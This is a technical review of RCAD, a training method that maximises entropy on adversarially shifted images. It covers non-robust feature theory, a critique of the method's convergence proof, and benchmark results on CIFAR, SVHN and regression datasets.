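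They define a feature as any function $f(x)$ of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of $\pm1$, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

over the whole source of the data, rather than in one sample. It is also robust if it remains useful after an adversary has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

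A useful feature that isn't robust helps classify ordinary images, but a change too small for a person to notice can reverse it. A chance correlation is not useful by this definition.

To see what adversarial changes contain, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images of a network trained in the standard way. For each image, they picked a target class, changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified the image as that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the resulting dataset looks badly mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

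| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score below the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from the tiny alterations. The test images played no part in making those alterations, so Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the features are useful "rather than artifacts of finite-sample overfitting".

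A possible weakness of the random version is that the alterations might also have added faint traces of features that people can see. Ilyas and colleagues note that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy. This leakage cannot easily explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

A second experiment suggests that these features are properties of the data rather than of one training method. Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on it in the standard way was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the dataset from a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

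Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that this is not true of all adversarial examples. Nakkiran constructed some that do not fool other networks and contain no features a new network can learn from. These reflect quirks of one classifier rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and say their own results do not rule out other causes.

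*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extends the 2019 account and describes robust and non-robust features as entangled inside the network, which would make it hard to remove one without affecting the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges the idea that non-robust features are broadly useful. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both original explanations, separating samples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights.

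### What RCAD is likely to remove

The amount of noise in the adversarial direction probably depends on the amount of data. In the linear model, the adversarial direction is $-y\,w$, so it contains each feature in proportion to its weight. For the averaging classifier, with a core weight of about $\beta$ and squared noise weights that sum to about $d/n$, the noise features' share of the squared length is

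$$\frac{d/n}{\beta^2 + d/n}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and 3,072 noise features, this is 86% for 2,000 images but 20% for 50,000. So the premise that adversarial directions are mostly noise could be roughly right for the small version of CIFAR-100 and wrong for the full one. CIFAR-10, which Ilyas and colleagues used, also has 50,000 training images. Repeating their relabelling experiment with RCAD's generated images at both sample sizes could test this.

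However, RCAD can work even if the premise is false. In the worked example, 64% of the squared length of the step lay along the core feature. The step helped because it cancelled the core feature and left some noise behind. The noise value also fell, from 0.9 to 0.48, so the new point is an amplified sample only in the sense that the noise now outweighs the core feature.

In real images, useful non-robust features may also remain after the step. The entropy term lowers the network's confidence in whatever remains, whether it is noise or something that would have helped on new images. RCAD raised test accuracy on most of the benchmarks that Setlur and colleagues tried, so any harm from losing useful features must have been smaller than the method's benefit there, but we can't tell from the accuracy gain which features the network stopped using.

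Some non-robust features may themselves be shortcuts. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the training data, where a shortcut predicts the label as well as a core feature does. Their result shows that chance correlations do not explain the accuracy in the table, but it does not show that the features would predict the label in another setting.

RCAD can even increase reliance on a strong shortcut. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut, and a majority example has the value 1 for both. With $\alpha = 0.7$, RCAD moves the example to $(0.58, 0.44)$, reducing the shortcut more than the core feature because the shortcut has the larger weight. The gradient at this new point is $(-0.29, -0.22)$. After an update with a learning rate of 0.1 and rescaling, the core weight falls to 0.592 and the shortcut weight rises to 0.806.

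For a minority example, $(1, -1)$, the gradient is $(+0.24, -0.63)$, which favours the core feature. But if only 5% of the examples are in the minority, the average gradient is $(-0.26, -0.24)$ and the core weight still falls after rescaling. This calculation covers only the entropy term and one step size, and a step longer than 1.4 would reverse the effect on the majority example. It still shows that a method that works on noise in the toy model can reduce the core weight when the shortcut is the dominant feature.

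### Comparison with related methods

RCAD combines two older ideas, reducing a network's confidence and training it on adversarially altered images. Label smoothing reduces confidence by giving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability to the wrong labels, and the confidence penalty does so by rewarding entropy on the original training images. Adversarial training and ME-ADA train on altered images but keep the original labels.

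| Method | Images it uses | Training target | Effect on confidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Original images | Right label, with a share $\varepsilon$ for the others | Lowers it |
| Confidence penalty | Original images | Right label, with a reward for entropy | Lowers it |
| Adversarial training | Images slightly altered to raise the loss | Original label | Raises it |
| ME-ADA | Images altered to raise both loss and entropy, with a penalty for distance | Original label | Raises it |
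| RCAD | Images moved far along the adversarial direction | Equal probability for every label | Lowers it |

ME-ADA (maximum entropy adversarial data augmentation) and RCAD both maximise entropy, but at different steps. ME-ADA does so when it chooses the altered image, and then trains the network to give that image its original label with confidence. RCAD chooses the image using the loss alone and maximises entropy when it updates the weights.

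The confidence penalty has almost the same formula as RCAD, with $H_w(x)$ in place of $H_w(\tilde x)$, but the effect is very different at the same strength. For two labels, the loss $-\ln p - \lambda H(p)$ on an original image is lowest when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.02$ this gives log-odds of about 50, so the network can still become practically certain. Even at $\lambda = 0.1$ the optimal probability is about 0.99995. On an original image, the loss for the correct label easily outweighs the entropy term. But $\tilde x$ has no label to fit, so even a small $\lambda$ can have an effect there.

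Setlur and colleagues also applied label smoothing to adversarial samples, made either with a short step or with RCAD's long step. The short-step version did clearly worse than RCAD, while the long-step version did about as well or better on a few datasets. This suggests that the choice of images matters more than the formula for lowering confidence.

The comparison with adversarial training is less direct because the two methods have different goals. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to stop a network from relying on features that small changes to an image can reverse. Some of those features are useful, so a more robust network can be less accurate on ordinary images. RCAD was designed for accuracy on ordinary images and does not constrain the network's answer after a small change.

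Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, later applied the idea of lowering confidence to adversarial training. They noticed that networks late in adversarial training were overconfident about the altered training images, and that the most robust networks were less so. In each update, their method, Decrease Adversarial Certainty (DAC), first changes the weights to reduce the variance across labels of the network's raw scores on adversarial images. It then uses those weights to generate new adversarial images and trains the network to give them their original labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried measuring certainty by entropy, but variance gave better results. DAC made networks more robust, which they point out is a different goal from RCAD's.

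### How it goes wrong

Most of RCAD's likely failures come from the step size or from how networks become confident. The table lists what to look for during training.

| Problem | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The step is too short | The core feature survives, and the entropy term penalises it | Generated images look like the originals, and accuracy stays flat or falls |
| The step is too long | The core feature reverses, and the network is confident in another label | Generated images get confident wrong labels, and a smaller $\alpha$ works better |
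| The input gradient vanishes | Well-fitted images hardly move | The distance between $x$ and $\tilde x$ shrinks during training |
| The network is too certain at $\tilde x$ | The entropy has almost no gradient | Entropy on generated images stays near zero |
| $\lambda$ is too large | The entropy term competes with fitting the labels | Training loss stays high and predictions are vague on ordinary images |
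| Useful features disappear | The network loses non-robust features that predict on new data | Training and validation accuracy fall together |
| A shortcut dominates | The entropy term reduces the core weight | Average accuracy holds up while the worst group gets worse |
| The network recognises altered images | It lowers its confidence only on images that look unnatural | Entropy at $\tilde x$ is high, but swapping the feature in ordinary images still changes the answer |

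The vanishing gradient is a particular concern for overparameterised networks. For a logistic classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $-(1-p)\,y\,w$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the step shrinks by a factor of 50. RCAD then acts almost like a confidence penalty on the original images, and such a penalty has little effect at these values of $\lambda$. By contrast, the gradient of the margin loss in the toy model keeps its full length until the margin reaches $\gamma$, then drops to zero.

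Extreme confidence at the generated point causes a similar problem. For two labels with log-odds $z$, the gradient of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$. Its size is about 0.21 at $z = 2$ but only 0.0005 at $z = 10$. Maximising entropy therefore barely corrects a network that is badly overconfident about an altered image.

Starting RCAD too early can also do harm. Before a network has learned the core feature, the adversarial direction is largely unrelated to the features the network will eventually rely on, and the altered image may still contain most of the core feature. In their analysis, Setlur and colleagues therefore start RCAD from a classifier already trained with ERM.

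## When entropy maximisation provably removes noise features

Setlur and colleagues state a theorem that RCAD shrinks the noise weights to almost nothing in the linear model of chance correlations, which has one core feature and many noise features. The theorem covers the case where RCAD starts from the ERM solution and the step size suits the data. But the proof has a gap, and a short calculation gives the opposite result for part of the theorem's range. The mechanism does work under different conditions, which are close to those of their simulation.

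### The simplified problem

The analysis makes three changes to RCAD. Two of them, the margin loss and the use of $e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x|}$ in place of the entropy, already appeared in the hand-worked update. With the margin loss, RCAD lowers an example's margin $m = y\,(w\cdot x)$ by $\alpha$ if the margin was below $\gamma$, and otherwise leaves the example unchanged.

The exponential comes from *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020). They found in experiments that it has the same effect as the true entropy in their algorithms.

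The third change turns fitting the labels into a constraint. The simplified version maximises the entropy term alone, among classifiers that leave at most a fraction $\rho/2$ of the training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. Together the changes give

$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x_i|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb 1[m_i<\gamma]\le \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

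The proof rescales the weights to length 1 after every step, so any increase in the core weight must shrink the noise weights overall.

### The theorem

Write $w_1$ for the core weight and $w_2$ for the vector of noise weights. Let $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest variances among all the features within a class, and $v_{\text{tot}}$ their sum. Under the conditions below, the theorem gives

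$$\|w_2\|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad |w_1|\ge\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{after } O(\ln(1/\varepsilon)) \text{ steps},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample. The sample size must satisfy

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\beta^2 + v_{\max}\ln(1/\delta) + v_{\text{tot}}}{\gamma^2\,\text{erfc}\big(K\alpha/\sqrt{2v_{\min}}\big)^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Here $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant factor", $K$ and $c_0$ are constants, and $\text{erfc}(t)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance ½ exceeds $t$ in absolute value. The last column of the table gives the values from the linear simulation in the same paper.

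| Condition | In words | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta \gtrsim v_{\max}$ | The classes are far apart compared with the noise | 0.5 against 1 |
| $\beta \gtrsim \alpha$ | The step is not much longer than the class separation | 0.5 against 0.7 |
| $\alpha \gtrsim \max(\gamma, v_{\max})$ | The step is at least as long as the margin and the largest variance | 0.7 against 2 |
| $\gamma + c_0 v_{\min} \ge \beta$ | The margin is not far below the class separation | 2 against 0.5 |
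| Sample size | There are enough examples | 20 against more than $10^{23}$ |

The last figure is for $K = 1$, a hidden constant of 1 and $\delta = 5\%$. It is so large because the core feature has a variance of only 0.01, which makes the erfc term about $3\times10^{-12}$. Most of these conditions have some slack in their constants, but the proof uses $\alpha\ge\gamma$ exactly as stated, and the simulation violates it. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism outside the range the theorem covers.

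### How the proof goes

The first step, Lemma 5.2, shows that ERM has already learned part of the core feature. With enough data, a classifier that satisfies the constraint has a test error of at most $\rho$. Its margin on a new example has mean $\beta w_1$ and a standard deviation of at least $\sqrt{v_{\min}}$, so a low error requires

$$w_1 \ge \frac{\sqrt{v_{\min}}\;\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\beta}.$$

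For $\rho = 5\%$, $v_{\min} = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the core weight must be at least 0.55.

An untrained starting point gives no such guarantee. A random unit vector with 800 noise features has a core weight of magnitude about 0.035, and the weight is negative half the time. By the next lemma, RCAD increases this magnitude, so it would make a classifier with a negative core weight wrong more often.

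Lemma 5.4 then follows a single step of gradient ascent. It states that the gradient pushes $w_1$ away from zero and pulls $w_2$ towards it:

$$w_1\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_1} > 0, \qquad w_2\cdot\nabla_{w_2} M \le -c_1\|w_2\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the average of $e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x|}$ over new examples and $c_1$ is a positive constant. The pull on the noise weights is proportional to their size, so each step removes at least a fixed percentage of them, which is where the logarithm in the theorem comes from. If each step removed 5%, the noise weights would fall from 0.6 to 0.01 in about 80 steps and to 0.001 in about 45 more.

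The last part deals with sampling error, since RCAD uses the gradient on the training set and not $M$ itself. Setlur and colleagues adapt an argument by Chen and colleagues. The two gradients must agree to within an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, which requires about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples. The noise weights then shrink until they reach $\varepsilon$, and stay below it.

### A gap in the proof

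The problem is in Lemma 5.4. The starting classifier satisfies the constraint, so nearly all its training examples have margins of at least $\gamma$, and RCAD does not move those examples. Maximising entropy on an unmoved example just lowers its margin, and reducing the core weight is an effective way to do that.

According to the proof, the few examples that do move matter more than the rest because their factor of $e^{\beta w_1-\alpha}$ is much larger than the factor of $e^{-\beta w_1}$ for the rest. But a Gaussian tail probability multiplies the first factor. The proof treats this probability as a constant, although it shrinks very quickly as $\beta w_1$ rises above $\gamma$.

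When every feature has the same variance $v$, we can settle the direction of the gradient exactly. All weight vectors of length 1 then give margins with the same spread, and only the mean $\mu = \beta w_1$ changes. With $\alpha\ge\gamma$, every example that moves crosses the decision boundary, so an example with margin $m$ contributes

$$h(m) = \begin{cases} e^{m-\alpha} & \text{if } m<\gamma,\\ e^{-m} & \text{if } m\ge\gamma,\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dM}{d\mu} = \frac1v\,\mathbb E\big[(m-\mu)\,h(m)\big].$$

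The margins come in equally likely pairs, $\mu+t$ and $\mu-t$. In the proof, $\beta w_1\ge K\alpha$ with $K$ large, so $\mu$ is above both $\gamma$ and $\alpha/2$. The upper margin contributes $e^{-\mu-t}$. The lower one contributes $e^{-\mu+t}$ if it has not moved and $e^{\mu-t-\alpha}$ if it has, and both are larger than $e^{-\mu-t}$. Every pair therefore makes the derivative negative, so gradient ascent on $M$ lowers the core weight and raises the noise weights.

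The table compares the ideal classifier with one that also uses noise. The first two rows use the simulation's values, and the last two use $v = 1$, $\gamma = \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, which satisfy the theorem's conditions when $c_0 = 2$ and the hidden constants equal 1.

| Setting | Core and noise weights | Examples that move | Average of $e^{-\lvert w\cdot\tilde x\rvert}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
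| Simulation | 1, 0 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Simulation | 0.8, 0.6 | 99.6% | 0.63 |
| Theorem's range | 1, 0 | 2.3% | 0.086 |
| Theorem's range | 0.8, 0.6 | 8.1% | 0.153 |

RCAD prefers whichever classifier has the higher average. That is the ideal one in the simulation and the noisy one in the theorem's range.

Chen and colleagues' work on self-training, from which Setlur and colleagues took their data model, supports the same conclusion. In self-training, a classifier trained on labelled data goes on learning from unlabelled data. Chen and colleagues assume that the spurious features match the label in the labelled data but are pure noise in the unlabelled data. They prove that *minimising* entropy on the unlabelled examples drives the spurious weights to zero. In the range covered by Setlur and colleagues' theorem, RCAD reverses this process by maximising almost the same quantity on examples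 that have hardly moved.

Their result requires the core weights to have a length of at least ½ at the start and the spurious features to contribute only a small variance to the score. If the classifier does not use the core feature at all, larger spurious weights push every prediction further from zero, so minimising entropy increases those weights. Entropy minimisation can also fail when the starting classifier is accurate. If most examples are already classified with extreme confidence, they produce almost no gradient, and a small group of uncertain examples can then increase the spurious weights. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) points out that a strong spurious correlation clearly violates the condition on the starting classifier, because any classifier trained on the labelled data will depend heavily on the spurious feature.

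### Conditions under which it works

RCAD works only if it moves examples, so suppose $\gamma$ is large enough that it moves all of them. The new margins then have mean $\beta w_1-\alpha$, and $M$ is the average of $e^{-|m-\alpha|}$. If every feature has the same variance and $\alpha\ge\beta$, this mean is at or below zero and approaches zero as $w_1$ grows. Since $e^{-|t|}$ is symmetric and peaks at zero, $M$ increases until $w_1 = 1$. This proves that the noise weights disappear on the population objective, but it doesn't establish how many examples RCAD needs. The conditions are nearly the reverse of the theorem's, because here the margin is longer than the step and the step is at least as long as the class separation.

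The simulation comes close to this case, except that the core feature varies much less than the noise. Setlur and colleagues ran ERM for 100 iterations, which left test accuracy at or below 70% and gave substantial weight to seven of the eight noise features. They then switched to RCAD for another 100 iterations. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the core weight rose steadily to about 1, the noise weights fell to about 0, and test accuracy reached 100%, whereas $\alpha = 0.01$ produced a worse classifier than ERM.

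Starting from the ERM solution may matter less here than the proof suggests. With the simulation's values, $M$ is 0.46 for a classifier that uses only noise, and it rises steadily to 0.82 as the core weight grows to 1. The step size $\alpha$ still matters, because the noise features have a larger variance than the core feature. When $\alpha$ is much too large, this extra spread brings some margins closer to $\alpha$, and the entropy term can favour noise again.

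### A two-layer network

Setlur and colleagues also tested RCAD on a small neural network. They used two moons, a standard test in which the two classes form crescents in two dimensions that no straight line can separate. They gave each point 623 extra coordinates, all zero, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all 625. They trained the network, which had 128 hidden units, on 20,000 examples. Its first layer alone had 80,000 weights, or four for each example.

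After 300 passes through the data, ERM classified every training example correctly but only 80.4% of new ones. The researchers repeated the test with more noise and with more dimensions.

| Method | 625 dimensions, noise 0.10 | 625 dimensions, noise 0.75 | 1,000 dimensions, noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.4% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| ME-ADA | 90.9% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
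| RCAD | 94.9% | 89.6% | 87.1% |

RCAD was the most accurate in all three settings, and its decision boundary, plotted along the two core coordinates, follows the crescents. This shows better than the linear simulation that the method can work in a network, since the boundary is curved and the network learns its own features. But ME-ADA, which trains for *high* confidence on its altered examples, achieved more than half of RCAD's gain over ERM in each setting. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training on strongly altered inputs, whatever the target. Accuracy also does not measure how much the hidden units still respond to noise, and at 94.9% accuracy the network probably still used it to some extent.

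### Weak core features and shortcuts

In the linear simulation, the core feature is both predictive and much less variable than the noise. The low variability helps RCAD because the entropy term favours features that give nearly equal margins. Suppose instead that the core feature has a standard deviation of 2, the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, and every example moves. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, the average of $e^{-|w\cdot\tilde x|}$ is 0.33 for a classifier that uses only the core feature and 0.46 for one that uses only noise. The entropy term then favours noise, even though the core feature alone would get 60% of new examples right.

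The linear analysis also covers a core feature that is a fixed combination of many pixels, because rotating the inputs and the weights together leaves every score unchanged. The analysis does not cover birds that appear in different places and poses. Chen and colleagues account for some of this variation by letting the core features form several separate clusters, which the RCAD theorem does not allow.

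Shortcuts are harder to remove than noise features, because the shortcut may be the feature with the lowest variance. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) prove in *For Better or For Worse?* that, under label smoothing, as the variance of the least variable feature goes to zero, so does the weight on the features that vary more. This happens because a smoothed label gives every example the same ideal log-odds, about 2.9 if the right label has a target of 0.95. The easiest way to give all the examples similar scores is to use the feature that varies least within each class, such as a fixed background. By contrast, ERM with a penalty on large weights puts at least half of its squared weight on the more variable features if they separate the classes better. In experiments on images with added spurious correlations, ERM with the penalty generalised, but label smoothing did not at any of the usual settings.

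Chidambaram and Ge did not study RCAD, but RCAD's entropy term similarly favours equal margins in the linear model. It should therefore remove a noisy feature more readily than a clean shortcut. In the RCAD model, the noise is also independent of the core feature, so removing the noise always improves accuracy on new examples from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli show for ridge regression that removing the noise may not improve accuracy when it is correlated with the core feature.

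### Networks that learn their features

A linear classifier with weights of length 1 has few options. It uses the same weights on $x$ and $\tilde x$, so it can lower its confidence on the altered examples only by changing how it treats the originals. A large network can treat the two differently. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, analyse a method that trains a network to predict equal probabilities on a set of extra inputs. For a sufficiently expressive network, the best prediction on an ordinary training input that also appears in the extra set is

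$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\mathbb 1[y=\text{true label}] + \lambda/k}{1+\lambda},$$

where $k$ is the number of labels, and on an unfamiliar extra input it is $1/k$ for every label. With two labels and $\lambda = 0.5$, the network gives the right label a probability of 0.83 on the first kind of input and 0.5 on the second. Choi and colleagues want this separation, because it lets the network decline to answer on unfamiliar inputs. For feature unlearning it is a warning, since nothing in the result requires the network to stop using any feature on ordinary inputs.

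The theory of shortcut learning gives another reason for doubt. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a network that eventually learned the core feature kept the shortcut in other neurons. Learning more of the core feature must reduce the weight on the spurious one in a linear classifier whose weight vector has fixed length, but it need not do so in a neural network.

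A later theorem does show, using a different method, that a network can learn a weak core feature without noise dominating. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study a two-layer network that learns its own filters from inputs with one signal patch and one noise patch. At every training step, they flip each label with a small probability. When the signal is weak and the noise has very many dimensions, standard gradient descent fits the training labels but has a test error of at least 24%. With label flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the test error falls towards zero as the number of noise dimensions grows relative to the square of the sample size.

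The flips work because the network learns each example's noise from that example alone. A flipped label undoes part of what the network has memorised about the example, which stops the memorisation from growing. All the examples share the signal, and the network keeps learning it because correct labels outnumber flipped ones at every step. In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip rate of 10%, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while test accuracy kept improving.

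On average, flipping labels has the same effect on the loss as label smoothing. Huang and colleagues get a good result because the signal in their setting is the same vector in every example, up to sign, so the core feature varies least. Chidambaram and Ge get a bad result without this condition. The proof by Huang and colleagues covers one type of activation function and full-batch gradient descent, and their method takes no adversarial step. Their result supports the broader idea that preventing a network from becoming certain can limit memorised noise, but it does not fill the gap in the proof for RCAD.

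## What entropy maximisation gained on benchmarks

Setlur and colleagues judged RCAD mainly by its accuracy on new images from the same source as the training data. RCAD improved accuracy on most benchmarks, usually by two percentage points or less.

### The 2022 evaluation

The evaluation used six image benchmarks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two random subsets of CIFAR-100 (with 2,000 and 10,000 training images and the original test set), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). On each benchmark, the researchers trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, for 200 passes through the training data. They kept the version with the best validation accuracy and repeated each run 10 times.

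They first added RCAD to four standard training methods:

- ordinary data augmentation, which makes small changes to the training images
- label smoothing
- CutOut and CutMix, which erase part of an image or replace it with a patch from another
- MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels

Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons, which covered four methods on six benchmarks. On the 2,000-image dataset, adding RCAD to label smoothing raised accuracy by about 3 points.

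They also compared RCAD on its own with ERM and with methods that train on adversarial images.

| Dataset | ERM | Adversarial training | ME-ADA | RCAD | RCAD's gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 images | 28.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 30.4% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 60.4% | 57.6% | 60.4% | 61.9% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 76.4% | 73.2% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 0.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.4% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 0.9 |
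| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 93.1% | 95.6% | 95.7% | 0.5 |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 0.1 |

RCAD had the highest accuracy in every row. The abstract reports that adding RCAD to existing methods improves accuracy by 1–3 points, but four of the six gains over ERM are below 1 point. ME-ADA achieved most of RCAD's gain on CIFAR-10 and the full CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet itself, the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, ResNet-50. Accuracy averaged over seven runs was 77.45% with ERM and 77.76% with RCAD. They call this result preliminary, partly because they did not tune RCAD's settings for ImageNet.

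RCAD can also use unlabelled images by treating the network's own predictions as labels. With 2,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and the rest unlabelled, it reached 33.0%, compared with 32.7% for virtual adversarial training, an established method that makes predictions stable under small changes to unlabelled images.

RCAD's result on the full CIFAR-100 is 77.3% in the comparison above but 77.7% in another table in the same paper, although the ERM result is 76.4% in both. The 95% confidence intervals are only about ±0.05 points, so variation between runs does not explain the difference. RCAD's gain over ERM is therefore either 0.9 or 1.3 points. Label smoothing alone reached 77.4%, which is between the two RCAD figures.

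The intervals may also understate the uncertainty for the small datasets. If all 10 runs used the same 2,000 images, the intervals leave out the variation between random samples. This variation matters for judging whether RCAD removes chance correlations, because those correlations differ from sample to sample.

### Gains by amount of data

Chance correlations weaken as a dataset grows, so a method that removes them should help less with more data. To test this, Setlur and colleagues used CIFAR-100 training sets of six sizes. The last column below gives RCAD's gain as a share of ERM's errors.

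| Training images | ERM | Label smoothing | RCAD | RCAD's gain in points | Share of ERM's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 2.9 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 18.9% | 19.7% | 21.3% | 2.4 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 60.4% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 1.5 | 3.8% |
| 50,000 | 76.4% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 1.3 | 5.5% |

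The gain falls from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points, as the account predicts. But ERM makes far more errors with 500 images than with 50,000, which leaves more room for improvement. As a share of ERM's errors, the gain stays at about 3% up to 5,000 images and then rises. Even with the lower figure of 77.3%, the share for the full dataset would be 3.8%.

If the networks fit nearly all their training labels, their test error is about equal to the gap between training and test accuracy, and RCAD closed only a small part of that gap at every size. But it removed about 74% of ERM's errors in the two-moons simulation with 625 dimensions and the lower noise level. Either noise features cause only a small part of the errors on CIFAR-100, or RCAD removes few of them.

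The comparison with label smoothing supports the chance-correlation account better. RCAD beats label smoothing by 0.9 to 1.6 points with up to 5,000 images, but by at most 0.4 points with 10,000 or more. Something in RCAD seems to help particularly when data is scarce, though these figures don't show what.

A larger network changed the pattern. The researchers repeated three of the tests with Wide ResNet 28-10, which is much wider than ResNet-18.

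| CIFAR-100 training images | Gain with ResNet-18 | ERM, Wide ResNet | RCAD, Wide ResNet | Gain with Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 30.2% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 62.5% | 62.9% | 0.4 |
| 50,000 | 0.9 | 81.2% | 81.4% | 0.2 |

The gain persisted with 2,000 images but shrank to 0.4 and 0.2 points on the larger datasets. The chance-correlation account does not clearly predict this, because a wider network may build more noise features from the same pixels but may also learn the core features better. Switching to the wider network raised ERM's accuracy on the full dataset by 4.8 points, several times as much as RCAD added to ResNet-18.

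### Distorted images, attacks and regression

Setlur and colleagues also trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with 15 kinds of distortion, including blur, fog and compression. RCAD consistently did better than ERM, by around 25 points on some distortions such as Gaussian noise, compared with half a point on clean images. This may be because RCAD makes a network rely less on fine pixel patterns, which noise destroys. But the improvement does not depend on maximising entropy in the weight update, since ME-ADA did about as well and it trains for high confidence on altered images.

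RCAD also made networks more resistant to a simple adversarial attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly in a single step. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced ERM's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.3% and RCAD's from 95.7% to 93.0%. On the full CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack was 67.4% for ERM, 74.5% for RCAD and 74.8% for ME-ADA. With 2,000 images, RCAD was best at 28.1%, compared with 27.2% for adversarial training. The attack was fairly mild, since even the ERM network lost only about 7 points on CIFAR-10, and attacks that take several steps would be a harder test.

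The regression tests used five small standard datasets and measured negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | ERM | ME-ADA | RCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.85 | 3.01 | 2.60 |
| Concrete | 3.25 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Energy | 1.85 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Wine | 0.97 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Yacht | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 |

RCAD did better than ERM on four of the five datasets and worse on Wine. Here the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss for a true value $y$ is

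$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

This loss can fall without any improvement in the predicted mean. If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss is 2.92 with $\sigma = 1$ but only 2.11 with $\sigma = 2$. RCAD's entropy term favours larger predicted variances, so the networks may have become better at estimating uncertainty without learning better features.

### From accuracy to unlearning

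None of the image experiments measured how much a network relied on any particular spurious feature before and after RCAD. Accuracy on new images should rise if a network stops using noise, but it could also rise if the network learns core features better, or even relies more on a shortcut that also holds in the test set.

Bombari and Mondelli's result for ridge regression is an example of this last case. With enough examples for each input dimension, the penalty with the lowest test loss lies where reliance on the spurious feature is still rising. They saw the same pattern on Color-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is partly correlated with the label. Relying on colour helps there because the correlation also holds in the test images.

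The same ambiguity applies to RCAD, although it is not a ridge penalty, and to any other method judged only by accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. The ambiguity arises only with shortcuts, because a chance correlation does not help predict the labels of new images. However, networks with equal test accuracy can differ in how much they rely on a feature even when it is pure noise.

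In an earlier study, *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2023) introduced a way to measure that reliance. They surrounded each CIFAR-10 training image with a frame of random noise unrelated to the label, trained a network, then blanked out the picture and showed the network only the frame. Spurious accuracy is how often the network still gives the label of the image that the frame came from. Guessing would give 10%. As they used more training images, test accuracy rose and spurious accuracy fell, including in two ResNets.

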